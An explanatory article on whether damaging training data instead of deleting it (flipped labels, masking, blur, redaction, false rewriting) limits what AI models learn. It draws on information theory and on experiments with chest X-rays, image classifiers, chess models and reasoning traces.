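# Does degrading training data, rather than deleting it, limit what AI models learn?

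## What degrading data means and what it is meant to prevent

Degrading training data means damaging it on purpose before training a model on it. The usual alternative is to delete it. Suppose a developer has a laboratory report on growing a dangerous bacterium and does not want an AI model to learn the recipe. Deleting the report would ensure that the model learns nothing from it. If the developer blacks out only the temperatures and quantities, the model could still learn which bacterium was grown, what equipment was used, the order of the steps, and what kind of number belongs in each gap. That may be harmless, and the remaining text may teach the model useful biology, but other documents may supply the missing numbers.

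Developers already both delete and degrade training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists automated steps to "detect, remove, or redact content" before pretraining and describes scrubbing personal information from the whole corpus.

### How a model learns from its data

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty is called the loss. Anything that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, so the model learns both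 private details and general principles. Training doesn't distinguish between the two in image models either, though the targets are different. A classifier learns to output the right label for a picture, and a diffusion model, the common kind of image generator, learns to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones.

Pretraining is a model's first, large training run. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of deletion by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, pretrained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is later, smaller training on chosen data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) pretrained models on educational web pages, then fine-tuned the largest ones on exam questions and conversations so that they would answer questions. A developer decides what goes into pretraining, but once a model's parameters are public, anyone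 can fine-tune it on any data. A model trained on degraded data only during fine-tuning starts with everything it learned in pretraining.

### The forms of damage

| Form | What happens to the training example | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The content stays intact but carries a false answer | An X-ray showing pneumonia has the label "healthy" |
| Added noise | Random values shift every part of the signal | A portrait looks like a badly tuned television picture |
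| Random masking | Chance decides which parts vanish | Four out of five pixels in a portrait are black |
| Blur and compression | Averages or a shorter description replace fine detail | A licence plate becomes a grey smear |
| Redaction of words | A marker takes the place of chosen words | "The patient, ████, is 54 years old" |
| False rewriting | The text reads well but its key content is untrue | A protocol gives the wrong temperature throughout |

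Most of these methods can be applied at different strengths. Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Ambient Diffusion*, trained image generators on pictures missing 0% to 90% of their pixels. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, corrupted the labels of chest X-rays at increasing levels from 10% to 40%. At each level, they flipped that percentage of the positive findings to negative and a quarter of that percentage of the negative findings to positive. They left the test labels unchanged, which is necessary for the score to reflect what the model learned.

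At full strength, several methods of degrading data amount to deletion. Pixelation, for example, divides a region into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the average colour. With a single block, a face becomes one flat patch, barely more informative than a black square. Wrong labels and false rewriting can go further than deletion, because they push a model towards a particular error instead of just leaving it without the information.

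### Why not simply delete

One reason to degrade data rather than delete it is that deletion can remove harmless content along with the harmful. As Rathi and Radford point out, unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise benign documents, so a filter that works on whole documents has to discard pages of text to remove a few lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering at scale.

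It is less clear how much this loss harms the model. EleutherAI filtered with a list of about 6,000 terms, which removed roughly a tenth of the training data, much of it harmless, yet scores on most general benchmarks barely changed. The group concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. For a broad subject in an enormous web corpus, the loss of harmless content is therefore a weaker argument against filtering than it sounds.

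The case for degrading data rather than deleting it is much stronger for small collections about people. Every record in a hospital's archive belongs to a patient, so a filter that removed all private records would remove the whole archive. Daras and colleagues say researchers want a model that learns what X-ray scans look like in general without memorising the scans of particular patients. Photographs of street scenes pose the same problem because they can show people's faces. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) hid the faces in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained a classifier on the result. Accuracy on test images was 75.85% with faces visible, and between 74.98% and 75.36% with faces blurred, pixelated, pixelated with added noise, or blacked out. Deleting every photograph with a person in it would have protected the same people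 but removed much more of the collection.

### Records, facts and skills

"Limiting what a model learns" can mean at least three things. A developer may want to stop the model from reproducing a single record, such as one patient's scan. Researchers call it memorisation when a model stores a training example in a form it can later reproduce. The developer may instead want to keep the model from learning a specific fact, such as the temperature in the protocol, or a general skill, such as recognising pneumonia or planning an experiment.

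Records, facts and skills call for very different amounts of damage. A record usually sits in one place, apart from some duplicates, so damaging that place may be enough. A fact tends to appear in many documents, and it may follow from others that never state it. A skill is spread over thousands of examples, none of them essential, and a model can still learn it when much of each example is missing. The same is true of deletion. Removing one scan out of 100,000 protects that patient but doesn't stop the model from learning to read scans.

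Models can learn most of the skill of detecting disease from chest X-rays that have lost much of their detail. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained disease classifiers on seven datasets, 816,183 X-rays in all, shrunk to either 512 × 512 or 224 × 224 pixels. In adults, the higher resolution improved the score by a median of about one percentage point. The gain was largest for small, localised abnormalities, while scores for findings in large structures barely changed.

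Unfortunately, the patient's identity survives too. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) used a public dataset without patient names to train a network to tell whether two X-rays came from the same person. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random same-patient pair above a random different-patient pair, was 0.994, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shapes of the lungs and ribs identified people. Anyone with one named scan could match it to the dataset and learn the diagnosis stored there.

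Damage aimed at identity does separate the information that identifies a patient from the information that shows disease. *LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) used scans of 256 × 256 pixels, a size at which networks trained to match scans of the same patient still scored 0.974. Its method encodes each scan in a compressed form, replaces the part that carries most of the patient-specific information with a blend of two other patients' values, and decodes the result into a new image. The matching score fell to 0.791 against attackers who had trained on such altered images. Disease classifiers trained on the altered scans and tested on untouched ones scored 0.786, compared with 0.812 for classifiers trained on the originals, and about half of that loss came from the encoding and decoding alone.

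This separation is real but incomplete. An AUC of 0.791 is well above chance, and a simple search for similar structure still found the original of 34.7% of the altered scans. Diagnostic skill was also preserved unevenly, with materially worse detection of emphysema, which appears as a faint, diffuse texture. *A Utility-preserving De-identification Pipeline for Cross-hospital Radiology Data Sharing* (2026) describes the same pattern of comparable diagnosis and weaker identification with synthetic replacement scans.

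Cruder damage may remove both the information that identifies a patient and the information needed to detect disease. In *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) tried pixelation with heavy noise, and scores for both patient matching and disease detection dropped to near 0.5. But they had trained their disease classifier on clean scans, so the result shows only that this classifier could not detect disease in damaged ones. A classifier trained on damaged scans might have done better.

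The aim has a compact mathematical form. *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) treats a scan as a choice of which measurements to take, and looks for the choice that maximises

I(Y;T) − β I(Y;X).

Here Y stands for the measurements, T for the diagnosis, X for the full image, and I for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. With a positive β, the formula gives higher scores to measurements that reveal the diagnosis and lower scores to those that would let someone rebuild the image. Measurements can do the first without the second only to the extent that the diagnosis needs less information than the image contains. A similar condition plausibly holds for many skills, but often not for a single fact, because the fact may be the content the developer has to hide.

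### Measuring what the model learned

Researchers use four main measures. Most of the figures below come from deletion experiments, but the measures apply just as well to degraded data.

Test loss is the average prediction penalty on text that the model never trained on. It changes smoothly and works for small models, whose exam accuracy can stay near chance whatever the training data contained. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use it in *DETER* for this reason. They also compute the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is closer to a measure of knowledge than the loss on running text. However, some methods act on the loss directly. Rathi and Radford note that a method that switches off learning on medical words will raise the loss on those words almost by construction, so they also tested their largest models on questions.

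Accuracy compared with chance is easier to interpret. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%, so a model that scores near 25% shows no usable knowledge of the answers. EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. When the group wrote similar questions and gave the models the relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models scored close to the unfiltered one. They had lacked the facts, but their ability to read a paper and draw an answer from it was largely intact.

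Compute slowdown expresses a difference in loss as a difference in computing. It is how many times more computing a model trained on filtered data needs to match one trained on unfiltered data in the forget domain, the subject that developers want to suppress. Rathi and Radford estimate it by finding how little computing an unfiltered model needs to perform as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models, with medicine as the forget domain, deleting documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and hiding individual medical tokens gave one of more than 7,000. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size, so the two should be reported together.

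The last measure is how much later training it takes to restore the ability, and it can make the same intervention look far weaker. Glarou and Jaggi deleted medical documents from the pretraining data of a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 0.10 million tokens, or about five for every million tokens of pretraining. When they hid medical tokens instead, it took 0.23 million. EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on 300 million tokens of expert-labelled papers, and they still scored below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio. The models and subjects differ, but the different tests of recovery probably explain much of the gap. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which is enough to lower its loss, but it needs to know particular facts to do well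 on an exam like WMDP-Bio.

### Random damage, systematic damage and side information

How much a model can recover from degraded data depends less on how bad each example looks than on whether the same information is missing from all of them. Random degradation removes different information from each example. Blacking out a random 80% of the pixels in each of many thousands of portraits still leaves every part of the face visible in some of them, so a model can learn what whole faces look like without seeing one. Systematic degradation removes the same information every time. If a black bar covers the eyes in every portrait, a model can't learn what eyes look like from them, however many there are.

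The same form of damage in the table can be random or systematic, depending on how it is applied. Flipping labels by chance is random, while labelling every case of emphysema as healthy is systematic. Blur of a fixed strength is systematic because it weakens the same fine detail everywhere. Redaction is meant to be systematic, but it becomes random if a program misses one mention in twenty, and the missed mentions may be enough for a model to learn what the redaction was meant to hide.

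Even systematic damage works only if the missing information can't be recovered from other sources. Anything outside the degraded data that helps recover it is called side information. This can be related text, clean data of the same kind, earlier training, or a document in the prompt. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is missing from a photograph but who can still be identified by the team and number on the shirt. Their privacy tests exclude such inferences, so they measure how well the face is hidden but not whether other clues reveal who the person is.

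Earlier training is the least visible source of this kind. Daras and colleagues took an image generator trained on ordinary pictures and fine-tuned it on 155 brain scans. Each scan was shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and a randomly placed box hid a quarter of it. The generator produced complete brains at 256 × 256 pixels. Because the boxes fell in different places, the scans together could show the whole brain. The extra sharpness came from the generator's earlier training, since none of the scans contained it. Such detail can look convincing even if it doesn't match any patient's brain.

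## When lost information can be recovered, and at what cost

Computation alone cannot recover information that a degraded record no longer contains. A model can only recover it from other examples or from side information. Depending on the kind of damage, this may take only a few times more data, or no dataset could be large enough.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the original data, Y the degraded copy, and M a model that learns from Y alone. The model depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that in this situation

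I(X;M) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I is again mutual information. In words, a model can't learn more about the original than the degraded copy retains. A better architecture or longer training can bring the left side closer to the right side, but never past it.

Real models rarely learn from Y alone. If S stands for all the side information, the bound becomes I(X;M) ≤ I(X;Y,S), and the right side can be larger than the sum of what Y and S reveal separately. Suppose a laboratory incubates two batches, A and B, and tosses a coin for each to choose between 30 and 37 degrees. A redacted report reveals only that the two temperatures differed, and a technician's separate email mentions that batch A was at 30 degrees. Either document alone provides zero bits about batch B's temperature, but together they provide one bit, enough to show that it was 37 degrees. A developer who checked the documents one at a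 time would have found no information about batch B's temperature to remove.

Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, used the same inequality to count how many examples a learner needs. To be accurate, the rule that the learner settles on must carry a certain number of bits about the true rule. Those bits can only come from the examples, so

number of examples ≥ bits required ÷ bits per example.

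Degradation lowers the bits per example. A larger collection can make up for this unless the number has fallen to zero.

Damaging training data can hide details of an individual record without preventing a model from learning a general skill. If a black box covers part of one patient's lung scan, a model can still learn from other patients' scans what lungs usually look like, but not whether that patient had a scar under the box.

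### Flipped labels

The extra data needed to recover the lost information is easiest to calculate when a program flips yes-or-no labels at random. If the labels are +1 and −1 and q is the probability of a flip, a label that should be +1 averages (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. The flips shrink the signal by that factor, but individual labels vary about as much as before. Since the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, a signal one fifth as strong needs 25 times as many examples. In general, the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2q)².

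| Labels flipped | Signal left | Data needed, compared with no flips | Most information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 0.029 bits |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 0.0072 bits |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times | 0.0003 bits |
| 50% | 0 | No amount is enough | 0 bits |

The last column is 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which sets a minimum on the number of labels a learner needs. Picking the right rule out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, so a learner needs at least 10 clean labels, or at least 344 if 40% are wrong.

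Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that learning is still possible when labels are flipped at random, at any rate below one half. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers, but the searches are sometimes wrong. The official compares many candidate rules and keeps the one that disagrees with the search results least often. If searches are wrong at rate q, the correct rule also disagrees with the results at rate q, because every disagreement is a search error. A rule that misjudges a share ε of travellers disagrees at rate q + ε(1 − 2q). For example, if 40% of searches are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the results and a rule that misjudges one traveller in five disagrees with 44%, a gap the official can detect with enough searches.

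Keeping the flip rate q secret gives little protection. Angluin and Laird point out that the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of q, provided the correct rule is one of them. Computation may be a bigger obstacle, but a developer shouldn't count on it either. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple family of rules, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. But they also found a different, fast method for a broader family that includes the simple one.

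Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a correction that fits into ordinary training. It replaces the usual penalty ℓ for a prediction t with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − q) ℓ(t, y) − q ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2q),

where y is the label in the damaged data. Suppose q is 0.4, and a prediction normally costs 0 if it matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The corrected costs are −2 for a match and 3 for a mismatch. A correct prediction matches the damaged label 60% of the time, so its average cost is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. A wrong prediction matches 40% of the time and costs 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1. These are the same averages that clean labels would give. The price is that individual costs now span five units instead of one, and five squared is the factor of 25 in the table. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods still reached more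 than 88% accuracy.

If the two kinds of label are flipped at different rates, the sum of the rates replaces 2q. At the harshest setting in the chest X-ray experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the rates were 40% and 10%. That leaves half the signal, so the formula predicts that training would need about four times as much data.

These factors are approximate. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) derived an upper and a lower bound on the error, which at a flip rate of 40% correspond to 9 and 5 times the data. Their general condition for recovery is that the corruption be reconstructible, meaning that a linear operation can undo its effect on the population as a whole, though not on each example. Random flips meet this condition at every rate except one half. Labelling every case of emphysema as healthy doesn't, because two hospitals with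 different amounts of emphysema could have identical labels.

Random flips are also the mildest kind of label damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reports that when an adversary chooses what to corrupt, no amount of data can bring the error below roughly the noise rate. Gentile and Helmbold analyse a construction that shows why. Suppose one training example in ten is of a rare type, and the adversary can replace one example in eleven. Out of 110 examples, the adversary turns 10 into fakes of the rare type with the wrong label. About 10 of the 100 genuine examples are also of the rare type, with the right label, so the learner can't tell which label is correct. A developer who degrades data on purpose can also choose which examples to corrupt, and may limit learning more by corrupting 9% of them this way than by randomly flipping the labels of 40%.

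### Masked pixels

Suppose a program blacks out a random 90% of the pixels in each of 30,000 portraits, aligned so that the eyes fall in the same place. Any given pixel is still visible in about 3,000 portraits, which is plenty to learn its usual brightness. Any given pair is visible together in about 300, enough to learn, for example, that the left and right eyes tend to match in colour. Any given three are visible together in about 30, and any given four in about 3. Because the number of examples falls so quickly, a model has to piece together patterns that involve many pixels from simpler relations.

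If all the portraits share one mask, all of these counts are zero for a hidden pixel. The theorem by Daras and colleagues behind Ambient Diffusion depends on the same distinction, because it in effect requires every pixel to have some chance of being visible.

Random masks protect an individual picture only if the picture keeps the same mask throughout training. Training programs often go through a small dataset dozens of times. If the program draws a new mask on each pass, and each mask hides 90% of the picture, only about 1% of the picture (0.9⁴⁴) has never been visible after 44 passes. The developer therefore has to damage the files once, before training, and give any duplicates the same mask.

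### Rounding

Rounding turns both 3.2 and 2.9 into 3 every time. The average of a million rounded copies of either number is still 3, so the copies can't be used to work out which number was rounded.

Adding random noise before rounding, which engineers call dithering, makes the value recoverable by averaging many copies. If the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, 3.2 becomes 3 in about 80% of the copies and 4 in the other 20%, so the average is about 3.2. With a hundred copies, the typical error in that average is about 0.04. The noise makes individual copies less accurate on average, but the collection contains more information about the original value.

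Differences between people can have the same effect as added noise. If a hospital rounds every patient's temperature to the nearest degree, the average over thousands of patients will still be close to the truth, because about as many temperatures round up as down, but the decimals in each patient's reading are lost. Blur and compression of a fixed strength resemble rounding, although small shifts of the camera between pictures can act like the added noise.

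### Averages and shapes under Gaussian noise

Bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise does little to hide a distribution's average but can almost completely hide its shape. The statistician Aurore Delaigle gives the example of people's usual intake of a nutrient, which researchers can only measure with error. Suppose the true intake varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. The error raises the variance of the measurements from 100 to 500, so a survey needs five times as many people to estimate the average as precisely as it would without the error. With 10,000 people, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2 milligrams.

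Now suppose the researchers want to know whether the population splits into two groups with different diets. The answer depends on the shape of the distribution, which the noise has blurred. Statisticians call the attempt to recover that shape deconvolution.

A distribution can be written as a sum of waves, with the higher-frequency waves carrying the finer detail. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency *u* by e^(−σ²u²/2). A statistician can divide by the same factor to restore the wave, but this also magnifies the sampling error, which is about 1/√n for n observations. Even a wave that started at full strength exceeds the sampling error only when n reaches roughly e^(σ²u²). That is around 8,000 observations for a wave about 2.1 noise standard deviations long, 9 million for one about 1.6 long, and 70 billion for one about 1.3 long.

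Fan (1991), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, wrote "the smoother, the harder", meaning that smoother noise makes the original distribution harder to recover. Fan's 1988 report of almost the same title gives rates for a moderately smooth density, one whose slope changes at a limited rate. Under Gaussian noise, the worst-case error falls only as 1/log n, where n is the sample size. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the sample size, from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. Under double-exponential noise, which is less smooth because it has a sharp peak, halving the error takes about 23 times the data, compared with about 6 times without noise.

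However, these rates describe the least favourable distributions. Butucea and Tsybakov (2004), in *Sharp optimality for density deconvolution with dominating bias*, object that people often take them to describe deconvolution in general. They prove that the error falls faster than any power of log n for much smoother densities, which include many textbook distributions.

A small amount of data can help far more than a large amount of noisier data. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, studied populations made up of k separate clusters. If the noise in the best samples is set to 1, a sample with noise σ counts for 1/σ⁴ as much as one of the best in finding the clusters' rough layout, and 1/σ^(4k−2) as much in finding their exact positions. With five clusters, a sample with twice the noise counts for 1/16 as much for the layout and 1/262,144 as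 much for the exact positions. In that case, if only 100 of 1,000 samples are good, nearly all the information about exact positions comes from those 100. A developer who relies on noise to hide fine detail could therefore lose most of the protection if even a small amount of clean data leaks in.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

A database owner can keep records private and give approximate answers to questions about them, instead of publishing damaged records. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how inaccurate the answers must be to protect the records. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. An attacker names random groups of people and asks how many in each group have the disease, and the owner adds error to every answer. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors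 stay well below √n, the attacker can rebuild almost the entire database using roughly n(log n)² questions and linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

The square root arises because the errors in a guess at the database partly cancel. If a guess is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, half in each direction, its count for a random group will still typically be off by about 16. If the owner's answers are accurate to within 3, one question about such a group will usually show that the guess is wrong. After enough questions, only guesses that are right about nearly everyone remain.

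In a database of 10,000 people, an error of about √n is 100 people, or 1% of the total, so protection on this scale can leave the statistics useful. But it only works against a limited attacker. Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker with unlimited questions and computing can defeat any error that doesn't grow in proportion to n. Damaged documents that overlap in content pose a similar risk, because each may be too vague to reveal anyone's data, but together they may fit only one set of values.

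### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds no matter what else an attacker knows. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006) set out the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A random procedure A, such as a training run, is ε-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

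Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This limit holds however an attacker processes the result and whatever other information they combine it with. Most ways of degrading data provide no comparable guarantee.

Random label flips satisfy the definition for the label only, with ε = ln((1 − q)/q). Flipping 40% of the labels gives an ε of about 0.41 and, as the table shows, requires 25 times as much data. Random masking doesn't satisfy the definition for any ε, even if it hides nine out of ten pixels, because the remaining pixels are exact. To train a model with this guarantee, developers usually leave the data intact, limit how much each example can change the model's parameters, and add noise to the updates.

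Differential privacy limits how much including a person's record in the training data can reveal about that person, but it doesn't limit what can be learned from the population. A differentially private model can still learn that a certain texture on an X-ray indicates emphysema. A doctor can then use the model to diagnose a patient from a new scan, whether or not the training data included that patient. This is what medical researchers want, but it makes differential privacy the wrong tool for preventing a model from learning a skill.

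Whether the guarantee can withhold a fact depends on how many documents contain the fact. Suppose a developer applies the guarantee to single documents, with ε = 0.1. If only one document contains the fact, the model can learn almost nothing from that document. If 100 documents contain it, the factor for all 100 together is e^(100 × 0.1) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no limit.

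## Training on wrong labels and flawed worked examples

A developer can corrupt only the labels in a training set and leave the pictures and documents intact. Theory predicts that random label flips increase the amount of data a learner needs but don't prevent it from learning. Neural networks have shown the same pattern in experiments, even when nearly all the labels were wrong.

### Correct labels diluted with random ones

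Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, started with a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures. For each one, they added up to 100 training examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They tested the trained networks on correctly labelled pictures. Most of the added examples reused the original pictures, but a check with new pictures gave almost identical results.

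| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST case, each correct label came with 100 random ones, about 10 of which were right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right. Assigning all 101 at random would have made about 10 right. The simplest network in the comparison reached only 40% accuracy, and larger networks generally did better.

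The random labels did so little harm because they pulled the network in every direction at once. Averaged over the whole dataset, the loss is proportional to

−log *p*(correct class) − (α/*m*) × the sum of log *p*(*k*) over all classes *k*,

where α is the number of random labels per correct one and *m* is the number of classes. The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. With α = 100 and ten digits, an ideally trained network would give the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. Its top guess would still be right every time.

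Real training averages over small batches of examples, in which the random labels don't cancel exactly. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more robust to these labels. When they used the formula above to imitate an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as α rose.

A network needed more data when more of its labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. This is close to the 21-fold increase that the rule for how many examples are needed with flipped labels would imply.

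This design kept every correct label, whereas a developer who degrades an existing collection replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues stress this difference, and found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding random ones. Randomising the labels of 10 in every 11 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures would leave about 5,500 untouched, well above the 2,000 needed at that ratio. Randomising 50 in every 51 would leave about 1,200, far short of the 10,000 needed. So random labels can keep a model from learning a skill if the collection is small enough and nobody can add to it.

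Wrong labels can even limit learning more than deletion does. If the developer deleted those 50 in every 51 pictures instead, the network would have the same 1,200 correct labels with no noise to average out. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needs fewer correct labels when there is less noise.

Errors that favoured one wrong class were no worse at first. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, the researchers made a particular wrong digit increasingly common, and accuracy barely changed until that digit was nearly as common as the right one. A developer who picks wrong labels deliberately can go past this point by making a false label the most common one. The researchers did not test that case because they assumed that nobody was choosing the errors to do harm.

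### Memorising wrong labels

A network can learn the general pattern and still memorise the wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. When all the labels were random, a network with 1.6 million parameters still learned to reproduce every one. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the network scored 9.78% on new pictures, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95% of about a million random labels.

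When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks again fitted the whole training set, errors included, but still did better than chance on new pictures. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels and reached the level of guessing only as that share approached 100%.

A hospital that randomises some diagnoses before training gives individual patients some protection, because any label the network memorises may be false. The network can still learn to recognise the disease.

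Neural networks can learn about images even when the labels are entirely random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled images and then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned general properties of the images. In other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised in the random task.

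### Students that outperform their teachers

Wrong labels often come from a weak teacher, whose mistakes aren't random. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored 90%, the student would score about 75%. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's raised the recovered share to nearly 80%.

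The student could do this because pretraining had already taught it most of what the task required, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to perform. Recovery was much poorer when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. The theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies two main limits. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

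Pretraining can't explain a similar result in chess, because the models were trained from scratch. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of online games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. They kept only games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,500 is expected to take about 95% of the points in games against a player rated 1,000.

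The models played this well only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move more often. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move and 20% fall for each of three different blunders. A model that imitates them exactly finds the good move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the most common move in effect takes a vote among the players, so it finds the good move every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, exact imitation can never beat the best player in the data, since it only averages the players' results, although a model can do so at a low enough temperature.

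But if half the players fall for the same trap, the vote picks the trap every time, so voting works only if the players make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than its data, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the games.

### Worked solutions with wrong numbers and answers

Language models learn to reason partly from worked examples, each of which gives a problem and a long written solution, often with false starts and corrections. Developers usually collect these from another model and discard the ones that end in a wrong answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering matters. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 solutions that they had damaged in various ways, then averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

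| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7 for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2.)

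They conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than its content. Their results support a milder claim. Fine-tuning on correct solutions added 12.1 points, while fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers added 8.9, about three quarters as much. With 70% of the digits randomised, the gain was about two thirds of that from correct solutions. Small differences between rows mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by 0.8 points.

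The sudden collapse between 70% and 100% looks like the same effect as in the label experiments. If a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones, the right digit still appears in 37% of cases, counting lucky matches, and each wrong digit in only 7%. At 100%, the right digit is no more likely than any other. Fine-tuning on solutions with every digit randomised failed to teach arithmetic and wrecked the ability the model already had. Deleting those solutions would have left that ability intact.

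A wrong final answer is also a poor sign that the reasoning is wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten wrong-answer solutions from a 27-billion-parameter model and judged that six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. To test worse errors, they had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct-answer solutions to train a model with 2 billion parameters. On a test of competition mathematics, it scored:

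- 23% after training on solutions with right answers
- 19% after training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers
- 18%, 14% and 12% when a quarter, a half and three quarters of the solutions were fabricated
- 8% when all of them were.

The model scored 12% without any fine-tuning. Thoroughly false reasoning can therefore weaken a skill the model already has, but only when the training data contains little sound reasoning. Results also depended on how much precision the task required. In a puzzle that asks for an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number, the small model scored 16% after training on solutions with wrong answers and 36% after training on solutions with right answers.

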